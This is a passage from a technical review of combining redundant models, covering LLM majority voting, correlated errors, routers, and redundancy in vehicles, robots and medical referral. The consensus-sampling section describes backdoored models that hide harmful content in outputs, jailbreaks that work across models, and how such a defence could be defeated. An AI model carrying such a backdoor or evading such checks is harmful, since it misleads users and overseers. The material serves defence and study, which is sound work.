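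Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers who each let a randomly chosen language model select the top quarter of applicants for one job. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the selections had been independent, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%. Part of the difference is legitimate, since an unsuitable applicant should do badly with every employer.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared the errors in probability forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now several generations old. The models estimated the chances of 568 events from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. Each error was the forecast minus the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Across pairs of models, the errors had a mean correlation of 0.77. The models may have learned some outcomes in training,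 but the correlation was 0.78 after excluding the 27% of questions where this seemed likely.

This measure overstates how much the models have in common, because both errors contain the same outcome. Suppose 40% of events happen, and two forecasters each predict 40% plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 10 points. Their forecasts are uncorrelated, but their errors have a correlation of 0.24/(0.24 + 0.01) = 0.96. All three models overestimated how likely events were, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. This is better evidence of a shared fault, and averaging the forecasts cannot remove it.

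Averaging the three models' forecasts would still have beaten each model alone. Spiro scores forecasts by their mean squared error, which was 0.161 for Claude and about 0.18 for each of the other two. A plain average of the three would have scored about 0.150, calculated from the published errors, biases and correlations. The combined forecast of Metaculus users scored 0.084.

### Fifteen models on Colombian law

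*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, October 2026) tested 15 newer models on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions that legal experts had reviewed. The models had no internet access and ranged from Command R, a 2024 model, to GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The first figure in the table is calculated from the individual scores.

| | Questions answered correctly |
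|---|---|
| Average model | 74.6% |
| Majority vote of all 15 | 84.3% |
| Best model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 90.5% |
| At least one model right | 98.4% |

Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority vote still scored nearly ten points higher than the average model and beat 11 of the 15 models. Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting does not help, which is true for someone who already knows that Gemini 3.1 Pro is the best model. The vote would have helped someone who had to choose a model without test results.

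The 98.4% is weak evidence for Manrique and colleagues' view that the models collectively know the answer and the vote fails to extract it. If fifteen models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.75¹⁵ = 98.7% of questions.

The vote failed on 48 questions. On 27 of them, at most three models were right. The other models, at least 12, split their votes among only three wrong options, so one of those got at least four votes and the right answer could not have won. On the remaining 21, four or more models were right but lost the vote. A vote among the strongest four models, or one with learned weights, might have recovered some of these, but Manrique and colleagues tested only an equal vote of all 15.

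Some of the shared failures came from the questions. A few asked about a document that the models had not received, one depended on a court ruling issued after their training data ended, and one had an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)". A committee cannot make up for such faults, just as separately written programs could not make up for an error in their shared specification.

### Why the gains level off

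Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, describe shared errors with a Gaussian copula, which links several yes-or-no events through hidden variables that follow bell curves. In the simplest version, each model has a hidden score on each question:

score of model j = √ρ·U + √(1 − ρ)·ξⱼ

Here U is how easy the question is for all models, and ξⱼ is specific to model j. Both follow the standard bell curve. A model with accuracy α answers wrongly if its score falls below Φ⁻¹(1 − α), where Φ is again the cumulative bell curve. The hidden correlation ρ is 0 if the models err independently and 1 if equally accurate models always err together.

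In a very large committee of equally good models, the individual parts cancel. More than half of the members are wrong exactly when √ρ·U alone falls below the threshold, so the error rate of the vote approaches

Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α)/√ρ)

This is positive whenever ρ is positive. Turkmen and colleagues prove that no other way of combining the answers does better. They measured an average ρ of 0.55 among 12 models on medical questions. The table applies the formula to members that are each right 80% of the time.

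| Members | Error of the vote, ρ = 0.55 | Error of the vote, independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 3 | 16.6% | 10.4% |
| 5 | 15.4% | 5.8% |
| 15 | 13.8% | 0.4% |
| Unlimited | 12.8% | 0% |

(A hidden correlation of 0.55 corresponds here to a correlation of about 0.33 between the errors.) The first four additional members lower the error by 4.6 points, and all later members together lower it by another 2.6.

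### Why the best committee may leave out good models

Turkmen and colleagues prove that if errors were independent, the best committee of a given size would consist of the most accurate models. When errors are correlated, a committee that includes less accurate models can do better. Suppose three models are each right 85% of the time and make exactly the same mistakes, so their majority vote is also right 85% of the time. Replacing two of them with models that are right only 80% of the time raises the vote's accuracy to 91.2%, provided the three models' errors are then independent.

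Turkmen and colleagues build a committee by adding one model at a time, always the one whose answers provide the most new information about the correct answer. They tested this on medical exam questions converted to true-or-false form. In one run, the method first selected GPT-5-chat (83.1% accurate) and GPT-4.1 (82.2%). It then skipped the other OpenAI models, whose errors were similar, and selected Qwen3-235B (77.4%), Kimi K2 (76.3%) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (72.9%).

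Committees of five chosen this way had an average error of 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models. The benefit over a single model was small, since GPT-5-chat alone erred on 16.9% of questions in that run. On general-knowledge questions, the best committees had an error of 14.1%, while GPT-4.1 alone had an error of about 15.0%.

Choosing members mainly for their differences worked less well. A selection rule that rewarded accuracy but penalised overlap added Llama 3.1 8B (66.0% accuracy) and GPT-4.1-nano (66.8%) to GPT-5-chat, and the committee's error levelled off at about 17.3%.

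Very large committees did worse than medium ones because their votes can form too many patterns. Turkmen and colleagues use examples to learn which answer is more likely for each pattern, but 8,000 examples are too few to learn all 2¹³ = 8,192 patterns that 13 true-or-false votes can form. With all 13 models, the error on general-knowledge questions rose to 17.1%.

*Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026), an audit by a different Kim, tested five diversity measures that a developer might use to choose a good committee. It covered all 4,060 possible trios of 30 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 356 difficult multiple-choice questions.

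One measure of diversity is the share of questions that two models do not both get right. If both models are right on 70 of 100 questions, exactly one is right on 18, and neither is right on 12, the measure is 30%. It rises when the models disagree more, but also when they get worse. In the audit, it ranked the trios almost exactly as their average error rate did, with a rank correlation of 0.99, so a developer who maximised it would mostly be selecting weak models.

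Kim found that, after adjusting for accuracy, a trio of models gained less from voting when pairs of its members both got a larger share of questions wrong. This was the most consistent relation Kim found, but the measure is still a poor guide to choosing a committee. When Kim used it to predict which trios would beat their best member on new questions, it scored 0.60 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

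Voting did better than the best member in only 10% of trios. The figure was 19% when Kim chose the best member using half the questions and compared it with the vote on the other half, as a developer would have to. Voting rarely helps partly because the models differ in accuracy. Three models that are right 85%, 75% and 65% of the time reach only 84.9% by voting, even if their errors are independent.

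### Questions that every model gets wrong

Voting, like any other method that picks one of the members' answers, fails when every member is wrong. Chen measured how often this happens with 67 models from 21 providers. The pool, from June 2026, includes models, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, newer than any in the other studies that name their models. Every model was wrong on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems (5.2%), so no method of choosing among their answers could exceed 94.8% accuracy.

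A Gaussian copula fitted to the same results predicts that all models fail on only 2.3% of the problems. The copula reproduces how often each pair of models fails together, but these pairwise rates do not determine how often a larger group does. For example, if three models are each wrong on half the questions and every pair is wrong together on a quarter, all three may be wrong on a quarter of the questions and exactly one on the rest. The same rates also result if exactly two models are wrong on three quarters of the questions and none on the rest, in which case all three are never wrong together.

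Chen attributes the gap to a group of questions that all the models get wrong for a common reason. The estimate rests on only 17 such questions, so the true rate could be anywhere from 3.0% to 8.1%. Turkmen and colleagues had found that the copula fitted the joint errors of their 12 models well, but Chen's results suggest that the fit gets worse as the committee grows.

How often all the models fail together also depends on whether the questions come with answer options. When Chen asked graduate-level science questions without options, all the models failed on the same 12.7% of them. With options, at least one model in a large committee is likely to be right by luck.

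Instead of having models vote, a developer can use a router, a program that sends each question to the model most likely to answer it correctly. On a mixture of benchmarks, the best of 15 models, Claude Opus 4.8, was right on 92.3% of questions, and at least one model was right on 96.7%. A perfect router would gain 4.4 points over Claude Opus 4.8. None of the four routers that Chen tried achieved a reliable gain. One of them, GPT-5-mini with a summary of every model's strengths, picked the strongest model every time.

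Agreement also gives little warning of shared errors. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) studied committees that discuss medical questions over several rounds. On the MedQA exam questions, the final level of agreement scored 0.512 at telling right conclusions from wrong ones, where 0.5 is again a coin toss. A score based on how the committee reached agreement did better, at 0.696.

*Unanimously Wrong* also tested whether a conclusion changed when the committee was shown evidence against it. Between 14.0% and 26.5% of wrong conclusions changed, compared with 3.3% to 5.5% of right ones. Suppose 900 of 1,000 conclusions are right, and 5% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones change. An operator who discarded every conclusion that changed would remove 20 of the 100 errors and lose 45 right answers. That may be worthwhile in medicine if a doctor handles the discarded cases, but the other 80 errors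 would remain.

### Where combining helps

Voting is most useful when the members are about equally good. In Chen's tests, a committee of different models with weakly correlated errors beat repeated answers from a single model when the committee's models were similar in quality. The majority can also outvote one unusually bad member, as it did with the programs written by coding agents.

In *RAL2M*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared several ways to combine five small open models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. The models had to judge whether a stored answer fitted a customer's question. Individually, they were right 55.5% of the time on average, and the best of them was right about 64% of the time. A majority vote of the models was right 60.2% of the time.

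In another system, models gave reasons for their judgements and a separate model drew the conclusion. The system's accuracy was 59.7%, about the same as the vote's, but it made very different errors. It almost never accepted a wrong answer, but its published scores imply that it accepted only about 7% of the right ones.

A trained combination was the most accurate, at 70.7%. Like stacking, it learns from labelled examples which models to trust. It also takes the question into account and learns how the models' judgements depend on one another. It needs a lot of training data. With about 5,800 examples, a tenth of the full set, its accuracy was 56.5%, below the plain vote's.

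### Abstaining when models do not agree

Some harmful outputs look harmless, such as an image with a credit card number hidden in its pixels or a long program with a deliberate weakness that no inspection will find. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) proposes a way to combine models that does not require anyone to recognise such outputs. The method relies on the probability each model assigns to each possible output. A model that hides a card number in an image assigns that exact image a much higher probability than the other models do.

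The user has k models and assumes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. The user also sets a maximum number of rounds, R. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Pick one of the k models at random and let it produce an output.
2. Compute the probability that each of the k models gives to this output.
3. Accept the output with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these numbers divided by the average of all k.
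4. If the output is not accepted, start again. After R rounds without an accepted output, abstain.

Suppose there are three models and s = 2. If all three give an output the same probability, the algorithm always accepts it. If one gives it 0.3 and the other two give it 0.0001, the ratio is 0.0001/0.10007, so the algorithm accepts it only 0.1% of the time.

The guarantee is that the probability of an unsafe output is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. In any one round, the chance of drawing a particular output and then accepting it is the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models assign to it. This is at most the average probability that the s safest models assign to it. Summing over all unsafe outputs shows that the risk in one round is at most the average risk of those models, and the risk over R rounds is at most R times that. If two of the three models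 each produce something unsafe once in a million times and R = 10, the combined risk is at most one in 100,000, whatever the third model does.

The guarantee requires at least s of the k models to be safe on the question at hand, though their errors need not be independent. It does not help if a single cause makes all the models unsafe. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect the method to work better against backdoors, which are hidden triggers planted in a model, than against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. To defeat the guarantee, a backdoor would have to be in more than k − s of the models, whereas the same jailbreak often works on many models at once. The guarantee also covers only one prompt at a time, so small leaks of information can add up over repeated use.

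The user must also be able to get the exact probability that each model assigns to any output. The safe models have to assign similar probabilities to the same outputs, or the algorithm will nearly always abstain. If each round has a 30% chance of producing an accepted output, the algorithm abstains after ten rounds 2.8% of the time, compared with 90% of the time if the chance is 1%.

Long texts make this difficult, because small differences multiply. If one model gives each word of a 100-word answer 90% of the probability that another does, it gives the whole answer 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%, of the probability. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that even harmless language models may overlap very little. They tested the method on artificial distributions and image generation. A follow-up, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), argues that the protection becomes much weaker when an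 attacker controls the unsafe models, and proposes excluding models that the algorithm identifies as unsafe for a particular task.

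## Redundant models in cars, aircraft, robots and medicine

If a committee of chatbots abstains, its user loses little. A vehicle, a robot or a hospital has to do something even when its models disagree. Engineers who build redundant components into such systems therefore have to choose a way to combine them and also decide what happens when they conflict. They call each separate path from sensor to decision a channel, and they mostly use three designs:

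- Voting: three or more channels assess the same situation, and the system acts on the majority's answer.
- Comparison: two channels must agree, and if they do not, the system switches to a fallback, such as stopping.
- Checking: a learned component proposes an action, and a simpler component can overrule it.

On the Space Shuttle, four computers ran in step and voted out any that disagreed, while a fifth, independent computer stood by as a backup. deVadoss and Artzt (2025), in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, propose a similar structure for AI models. They use a result from distributed computing that a system needs at least 3f + 1 modules to tolerate f modules that misbehave in any way, including by sending different answers to different modules. The guarantee holds only if no more than f modules fail, whatever the cause, so it no longer applies if glare misleads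 three of four camera models.

Their driving example shows another weakness of voting, which is that it ignores how bad each mistake would be. Four of five modules classify an object on the road as a plastic bag. The fifth classifies it as a person and votes to brake, but it is outvoted and the car drives on. If the fifth module is right in one such case in 100, driving on is the better choice only if hitting a person is less than 99 times as bad as braking for a bag.

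### Where stopping is safe

Suppose each channel gives a wrong yes-or-no answer once in 10,000 decisions, and the channels fail independently.

| Design | Wrong action | No agreed action |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1 in 10,000 | Never |
| Two channels that must agree | 1 in 100 million | About 2 in 10,000 |
| Majority of three | About 3 in 100 million | Never |

For a train, the pair is the safest of the three designs. When the channels disagree, the train brakes, the signals behind it hold other trains back, and the passengers arrive late. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so if it has nothing else to rely on, two disagreements in 10,000 decisions mean two failures, twice as many as with one channel. It needs a third channel to break the tie, or a backup that can fly the aircraft, such as a pilot or a simpler control program.

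A car lies in between, because stopping is safe in a car park but dangerous in the fast lane of a motorway. Needless stops can be a problem even at low speed. In *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (TIGARS), Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020) tested a self-driving golf cart that stopped completely after a single false braking signal. They propose that it should react only to several signals in a row, which reduces false stops but delays real ones. Waiting for two more images at ten images a second takes 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels 2.8 metres.

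### The effect of a small common cause

The figure of one in 100 million for the pair depends on independence. Let p be the failure rate of each channel and β the share of its failures that have a cause common to both. Then

P(both fail) = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p = 1/10,000 and β = 5%, the first term is 5 in a million and the second is about 9 in a billion, so nearly all of the pair's failures come from the common cause. The pair fails about 500 times as often as it would if the channels were independent.

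| Share of failures in common | Both channels fail | Failure-free tests needed for 95% confidence in this rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 100 million | 300 million |
| 1% | 1 in a million | 3 million |
| 5% | 5 in a million | 600,000 |
| 60% | 60 in a million | 50,000 |

Shared failures also reduce the benefit of improving each channel. Halving each channel's failure rate p divides the pair's failure rate by four if failures are independent, but only halves it if 5% of each channel's failures are shared. For the pair to fail only once in 100 million decisions, each channel could then fail only once in five million. A third channel would not help if the common cause affects it too.

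A common share of a few per cent is realistic for ordinary software. Bloomfield and colleagues report that in experiments with separately written programs, including a competition with thousands of entrants, a second version typically reduced the failure rate by a factor of ten to 100. At p = 1/10,000, that corresponds to a common share of roughly 1% to 10%. They also cite the North American power blackout of 2003, in which backup systems failed in the same way as the primary ones.

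### Testing the pair and testing its parts

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, calculate how many test images a developer would need to show directly that a car's vision system is safer than a human driver. German roads had about one death per 250 million kilometres in 2019. In the most favourable case:

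1. One labelled image for every 10 metres of driving gives 25 billion images per death.
2. With no failures at all, 95% confidence takes three times as many.
3. If the public expects machines to be ten times as safe as people, the number rises tenfold.
4. If only half of the acceptable risk may come from perception, it doubles again.

The total is 1.5 trillion images. At 0.775 euros each, labelling them would cost about 1.2 trillion euros, a third of Germany's annual economic output. Gottschalk and colleagues acknowledge that several of these factors are rough, but less favourable assumptions make the total thousands of times larger.

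Redundancy seems to greatly reduce the testing needed. The same assumptions require a rate of one failure per five billion kilometres, which takes about 15 billion kilometres of testing to demonstrate. If a system has two independent channels and fails dangerously only when both fail, each channel needs a rate of about one failure per 71,000 kilometres. By Gottschalk and colleagues' formula, testing both separately takes about 520,000 kilometres in total, nearly 29,000 times less.

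This saving assumes that the channels fail independently, which also needs evidence. In the earlier example, each channel fails once in 10,000 decisions. If an engineer examined 59 failures of one channel and found that the other was right every time, that would give 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of failures are shared, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. Collecting 59 failures takes about 590,000 decisions. To support the figure of one in 100 million, the engineer would have to show that no more than one failure in 10,000 is shared. That takes about 30,000 failures, or 300 million decisions, as many as testing the pair directly.

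### How strongly networks' failures coincide

Gottschalk and colleagues measured the error correlation between networks that classified letters, small photographs and three-dimensional digits. Even when the networks had different designs, starting weights and training data, the correlation was close to 0.60. If each channel fails once in 10,000 decisions, this correlation would let a second channel remove only about 40% of the failures. Penalising correlation during training could reduce its average to zero, but the individual networks then became less accurate. These were small academic tests, and the correlation may differ for the rare failures of a well-developed system.

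Doran and Reif (2020), in *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, tested the comparison design on 10,000 handwritten digits. Their two networks had the same layout but stored intermediate results with different precision.

| Arrangement | Right | Wrong | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| First network alone | 99.58% | 0.42% | – |
| Second network alone | 99.51% | 0.49% | – |
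| Both networks' scores added | 99.63% | 0.37% | – |
| Both networks must agree | 99.33% | 0.21% | 0.46% |

Requiring the two networks to agree roughly halved the number of undetected errors, but independent networks would have done far better. The published rates imply that both networks were wrong on 24 digits and gave the same wrong answer on 21 of them. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on about 0.2 digits. The 24 joint errors imply a correlation of about 0.53, close to the figure that Gottschalk and colleagues found.

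Pairing the first network with a less accurate one of a different design reduced undetected errors only slightly further, to 0.17%, and left 1.52% of digits undecided. Splitting the training data did not help. When Doran and Reif trained two networks on half of the digits each and added their scores, the pair was right 99.57% of the time, compared with 99.58% for one network trained on all of the digits.

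### Separate sensors

The strongest case for redundancy in cars is for channels that use separate sensors. A camera needs light, while lidar measures distance with its own laser and works in the dark. If one channel uses only cameras and the other only lidar or radar, many conditions that stop one from working should not affect the other. The developer could then test each channel to a modest standard and multiply the failure rates, as in the calculation above.

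The independent evidence supports part of this argument. Gottschalk and colleagues imitated separate sensors by giving up to five networks views of the same three-dimensional digit from different directions. This reduced the correlation more than varying the networks did, but not enough to justify the saving in test data. Views of one digit are much more alike than a camera image and a lidar scan, so the experiment probably understates how much real sensors can reduce the correlation.

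The golf cart used lidar partly to watch the area its camera could not see, and the lidar could override the controls if something came too close. In laboratory tests, Bloomfield and colleagues found that the lidar also missed or poorly located an obstacle in the camera's blind spot. The problem had not appeared in their computer simulation. Separate sensors do not help with a place that none of them covers, and channels with different sensors can still share mounting positions, power supplies or mistakes in the training labels.

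The two sensors also measured the distance to vehicles ahead, but a majority vote can't settle a disagreement between two measurements. The cart relied more on the lidar and used the camera as a check. This arrangement can detect a conflict, but it loses some of the benefit of having two sensors when the lidar is wrong.

### Voting on road signs and objects

*Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (Gao, Wen and Machida, 2025) uses three image networks of different designs to read traffic signs. Under a plain majority rule, the system gives no output when all three networks disagree, so the paper instead adds up their probabilities, with more weight on networks whose mistakes are less dangerous. Mistaking a 20 km/h limit for 70 km/h is a severe error, but confusing a school crossing with a cycle crossing matters less because both signs tell the driver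 to take care.

Gao and colleagues multiply the probability of each mistake by its severity to get a risk. Suppose one network makes a mistake of severity 1 on 2% of signs and another makes a mistake of severity 10 on 1%. The first is less accurate but gets more weight because its risk is 0.02, compared with 0.10 for the second. In tests, the weighted system made fewer severe errors and held up better than single networks against two standard ways of altering images to cause errors. An attacker who knows the voting rule could instead design alterations that fool the combined system. Researchers defeated several earlier ensemble defences this way.

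Detecting objects is harder than reading a sign, because one image can contain many objects, and a detector can miss some and report others that aren't there. In 2019 Machida adopted two measures for classifiers: coverage, the share of inputs on which at least one model is right, and certainty, the share on which all are right. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) extends them to count individual objects, including those falsely reported. If two detectors examine an image and both find a person, only one finds a bicycle and neither finds a dog, coverage is 2/3 and certainty is 1/3. The share that any voting rule gets right should be at least the certainty and at most the coverage.

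They tested up to five detectors on 2,000 images from a driving simulator. The vote kept an object if at least half of the detectors reported it. The last column shows mean average precision, a standard score from 0 to 1 that rises as more objects are found and falls with false detections.

| Detectors | Coverage | Certainty | Precision score of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.806 | 0.806 | 0.522 |
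| 2 | 0.904 | 0.725 | 0.580 |
| 3 | 0.932 | 0.700 | 0.560 |
| 4 | 0.950 | 0.667 | 0.609 |
| 5 | 0.956 | 0.628 | 0.559 |

Coverage rose with every detector, but the vote's score did not. One likely reason is that the voting rule loosened and then tightened, as an object needed reports from two of three detectors, then two of four, then three of five. High coverage also overstates what a vote can achieve, as it did for the language models on Colombian law, because the voting rule cannot identify which detector is right.

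The best single detector, RetinaNet, scored 0.588. The four-detector vote scored 0.021 higher. Of the 35 possible trios from a larger pool of seven detectors, only one beat RetinaNet under any of the three voting rules tested, and it did so by 0.005. The trio with the highest coverage, 0.947, scored at most 0.557. Three detectors from the YOLO family of designs had a coverage of only 0.869, so related designs shared more of their errors.

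Using one detector with five cameras raised coverage to 0.903, but the vote's score fell from 0.522 to 0.374. The score fell partly because Nagao and Machida compared every camera's detections with object positions in the central camera's view, although the other cameras stood up to 60 centimetres to the side. A car would have to convert positions between cameras before combining the detections by vote.

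The choice of rule also depends on which error is worse. Keeping every object that any detector reports is safer for avoiding pedestrians, but a false alarm from a single detector can then make the car brake. Requiring all detectors to agree reduces false alarms but makes the car more likely to miss a pedestrian.

### Rain, fog and snow

*Prediction Accuracy & Reliability* (Diet, Kassem Sbeyti and Karg, 2024) tested deep ensembles of five networks on traffic photographs, each cropped to show one main object. The networks named the object and, as a separate task, drew a box around it. The overlap column gives the area shared by the predicted and true boxes, divided by the total area they cover together.

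| Photographs | Accuracy, one network | Accuracy, ensemble | Overlap, one network | Overlap, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conditions | 94.8% | 96.1% | 0.858 | 0.867 |
| Real bad weather, mostly snow | 92.8% | 95.7% | 0.815 | 0.827 |
| Unusual vehicles and postures | 89.5% | 91.3% | 0.817 | 0.826 |
| Simulated heavy fog | 83.0% | 84.2% | 0.784 | 0.797 |
| Simulated light rain | 85.0% | 88.1% | 0.823 | 0.826 |
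| Simulated heavy rain | 72.9% | 77.5% | 0.769 | 0.768 |

(The snow and unusual-object tests had only two categories, so their accuracies are not directly comparable with the others.)

The ensemble was more accurate than the single network under every condition, and its largest gain was in heavy rain. But it was still wrong on 22.5% of photographs in heavy rain, nearly six times its error rate in ordinary conditions, and its boxes were no better than the single network's. Its confidence remained well calibrated in heavy rain, with a calibration error of 0.013 compared with 0.032 for the single network. The training set contained nearly 1,900 photographs taken in rain, which may have helped.

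The spread between ensemble members was a poor measure of uncertainty about the boxes' positions. Monte Carlo dropout was better calibrated in every condition except heavy rain. Spread alone was also a poor measure of uncertainty in Chavare's crash simulations.

Every cut-out contained a known object, so the benchmark does not measure how often a network misses an object entirely, which is the more dangerous failure in a car.

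### A checker for a robot arm

A checker can be simpler than the component it monitors, because it only has to detect danger. Doran and Reif mention a factory system in which a network fills in missing sensor readings, and fixed rules discard any value outside set bounds. The network can be wrong without endangering the process, as long as the rules are right. Similarly, a lidar system can stop a car before an obstacle without identifying the obstacle. But few such rules exist for tasks like inserting a plug, where safety depends on subtle contact between objects, so the checker may have to be learned.

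In *SEVI*, Shithil and Liu (2026) trained such a checker for robots that learn by trial and error. It predicts the risk of each proposed action and how uncertain that prediction is. If the risk or the uncertainty is too high, a second control program, trained on human demonstrations, moves the robot back to a safer position. Like the evidential network in the oil-spill simulations, the checker needs only one pass through one network.

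The next table compares it with a deep ensemble. Balanced accuracy averages the share of unsafe attempts that the checker flags and the share of safe attempts that it lets through, so guessing scores 0.5. The shifted tests changed details such as the scene's appearance or the cable layout.

| Task | Ensemble, familiar | Single pass, familiar | Ensemble, shifted | Single pass, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
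| Pulling a block from a stack (simulated) | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Moving a nut onto a peg (simulated) | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Inserting a USB plug (real robot) | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.74 |

The single-pass method did better on every task. It was also faster on the real robot, taking 2.6 milliseconds per decision rather than 8.2, though this robot acts only every 100 milliseconds, so either would have been fast enough. Its advantage depended on the uncertainty estimate. Using predicted risk alone, it scored 0.59 on the shifted USB task, below the ensemble.

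Neither checker was reliable under distribution shift. On the USB task, the single-pass checker flagged 57% of unsafe attempts and the ensemble flagged 43%. If the robot's control program proposes a dangerous action once in 1,000 attempts, and the single-pass checker misses 43% of those, a dangerous action would still go undetected about once in 2,300 attempts.

The complete system reduced accidents during training. Unsafe events on the USB task fell from 56 per three-hour session with no checker to 32 with a checker that used only predicted risk, and to 15 with one that also used uncertainty. Shithil and Liu did not test the complete system with an ensemble as its checker, and the single-pass method is their own, so another group would have to confirm its lead. They also note that the robot sometimes switches back and forth between its two control programs, and that nothing guarantees the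 fallback is safe.

### Referring uncertain patients to a clinician

In medicine, the fallback is usually a person. A model analyzes every scan and refers those with uncertain results to a clinician. The safety of this arrangement depends on the errors the model makes on the scans it handles alone.

Suppose a model reads 1,000 scans, gets 100 wrong and refers the 200 it is least certain about to a clinician. If those 200 include 60 of the errors and the clinician corrects them all, 40 errors remain among the other 800 scans, or 5%. At a second hospital with a different scanner, the model gets 200 of 1,000 scans wrong, but the 200 it refers include only 70 of the errors, so 130 remain among the other 800, or about 16%. Clinicians review 200 scans at both hospitals, so their workload doesn't reveal the problem. If the model instead refers every scan below a fixed confidence, referrals may rise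 at the second hospital. That rise would be a warning, but there may be more referrals than the clinicians can handle.

It is uncertain how much an ensemble would help here. Jain and Bates's results on skin lesions suggest that a deep ensemble can rank cases well enough to decide which to refer to a clinician, but they did not test it on data from a different hospital. Combining two ordinary networks barely improved accuracy on the tissue images from a new hospital, but that comparison did not measure how many of the errors would have been referred to a clinician.

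The hospital has to check a random sample of the scans that the model did not refer, just as an ensemble's unanimous answers need to be sampled and checked, and repeat the check when its scanners or patients change. Clinicians should also give their opinion before they see the model's, because a confident wrong answer from the model could mislead them, and both channels would then make the same error.

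### What certification has to establish

Engineers and regulators have written detailed standards for conventional safety-critical software, such as DO-178C for aircraft, EN 50128 for railways and ISO 26262 for road vehicles. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by specialists from companies including Airbus, Renault and the French railway operator SNCF, explains why learned components fit these standards poorly. Conventional software follows written instructions, whereas a learned component's behaviour comes mainly from its training data, through a process that involves chance. The paper covers only models that finish learning before they enter service.

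When two conventional programs back each other up, reviewers can read both and look for a mistake they share. With two neural networks, reviewers would also have to compare where the training data came from, who labelled it and whether both networks started from the same pretrained model. Networks from two suppliers may have more in common than their separate development suggests.

Bloomfield and colleagues recommend that developers not assume failures are independent, and that they estimate failure correlation from experiments where possible. They also advise putting sensors from different manufacturers on separate channels, using different training data and development tools, and having a separate team test the models. These recommendations come from a research project and are not legal requirements.

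They also found that an update can invalidate earlier evidence. They doubled the training data for a network that detects attacks on computer systems and retrained it. Its accuracy on 170,603 test cases rose from 97.7% to 99%, but it got 784 cases wrong that it had previously got right. If a car's camera network changed in this way, its new errors might include obstacles that the lidar also misses. The two channels together could then fail more often even though the camera channel had become more accurate, so a developer would have to measure their joint failures again after every update.
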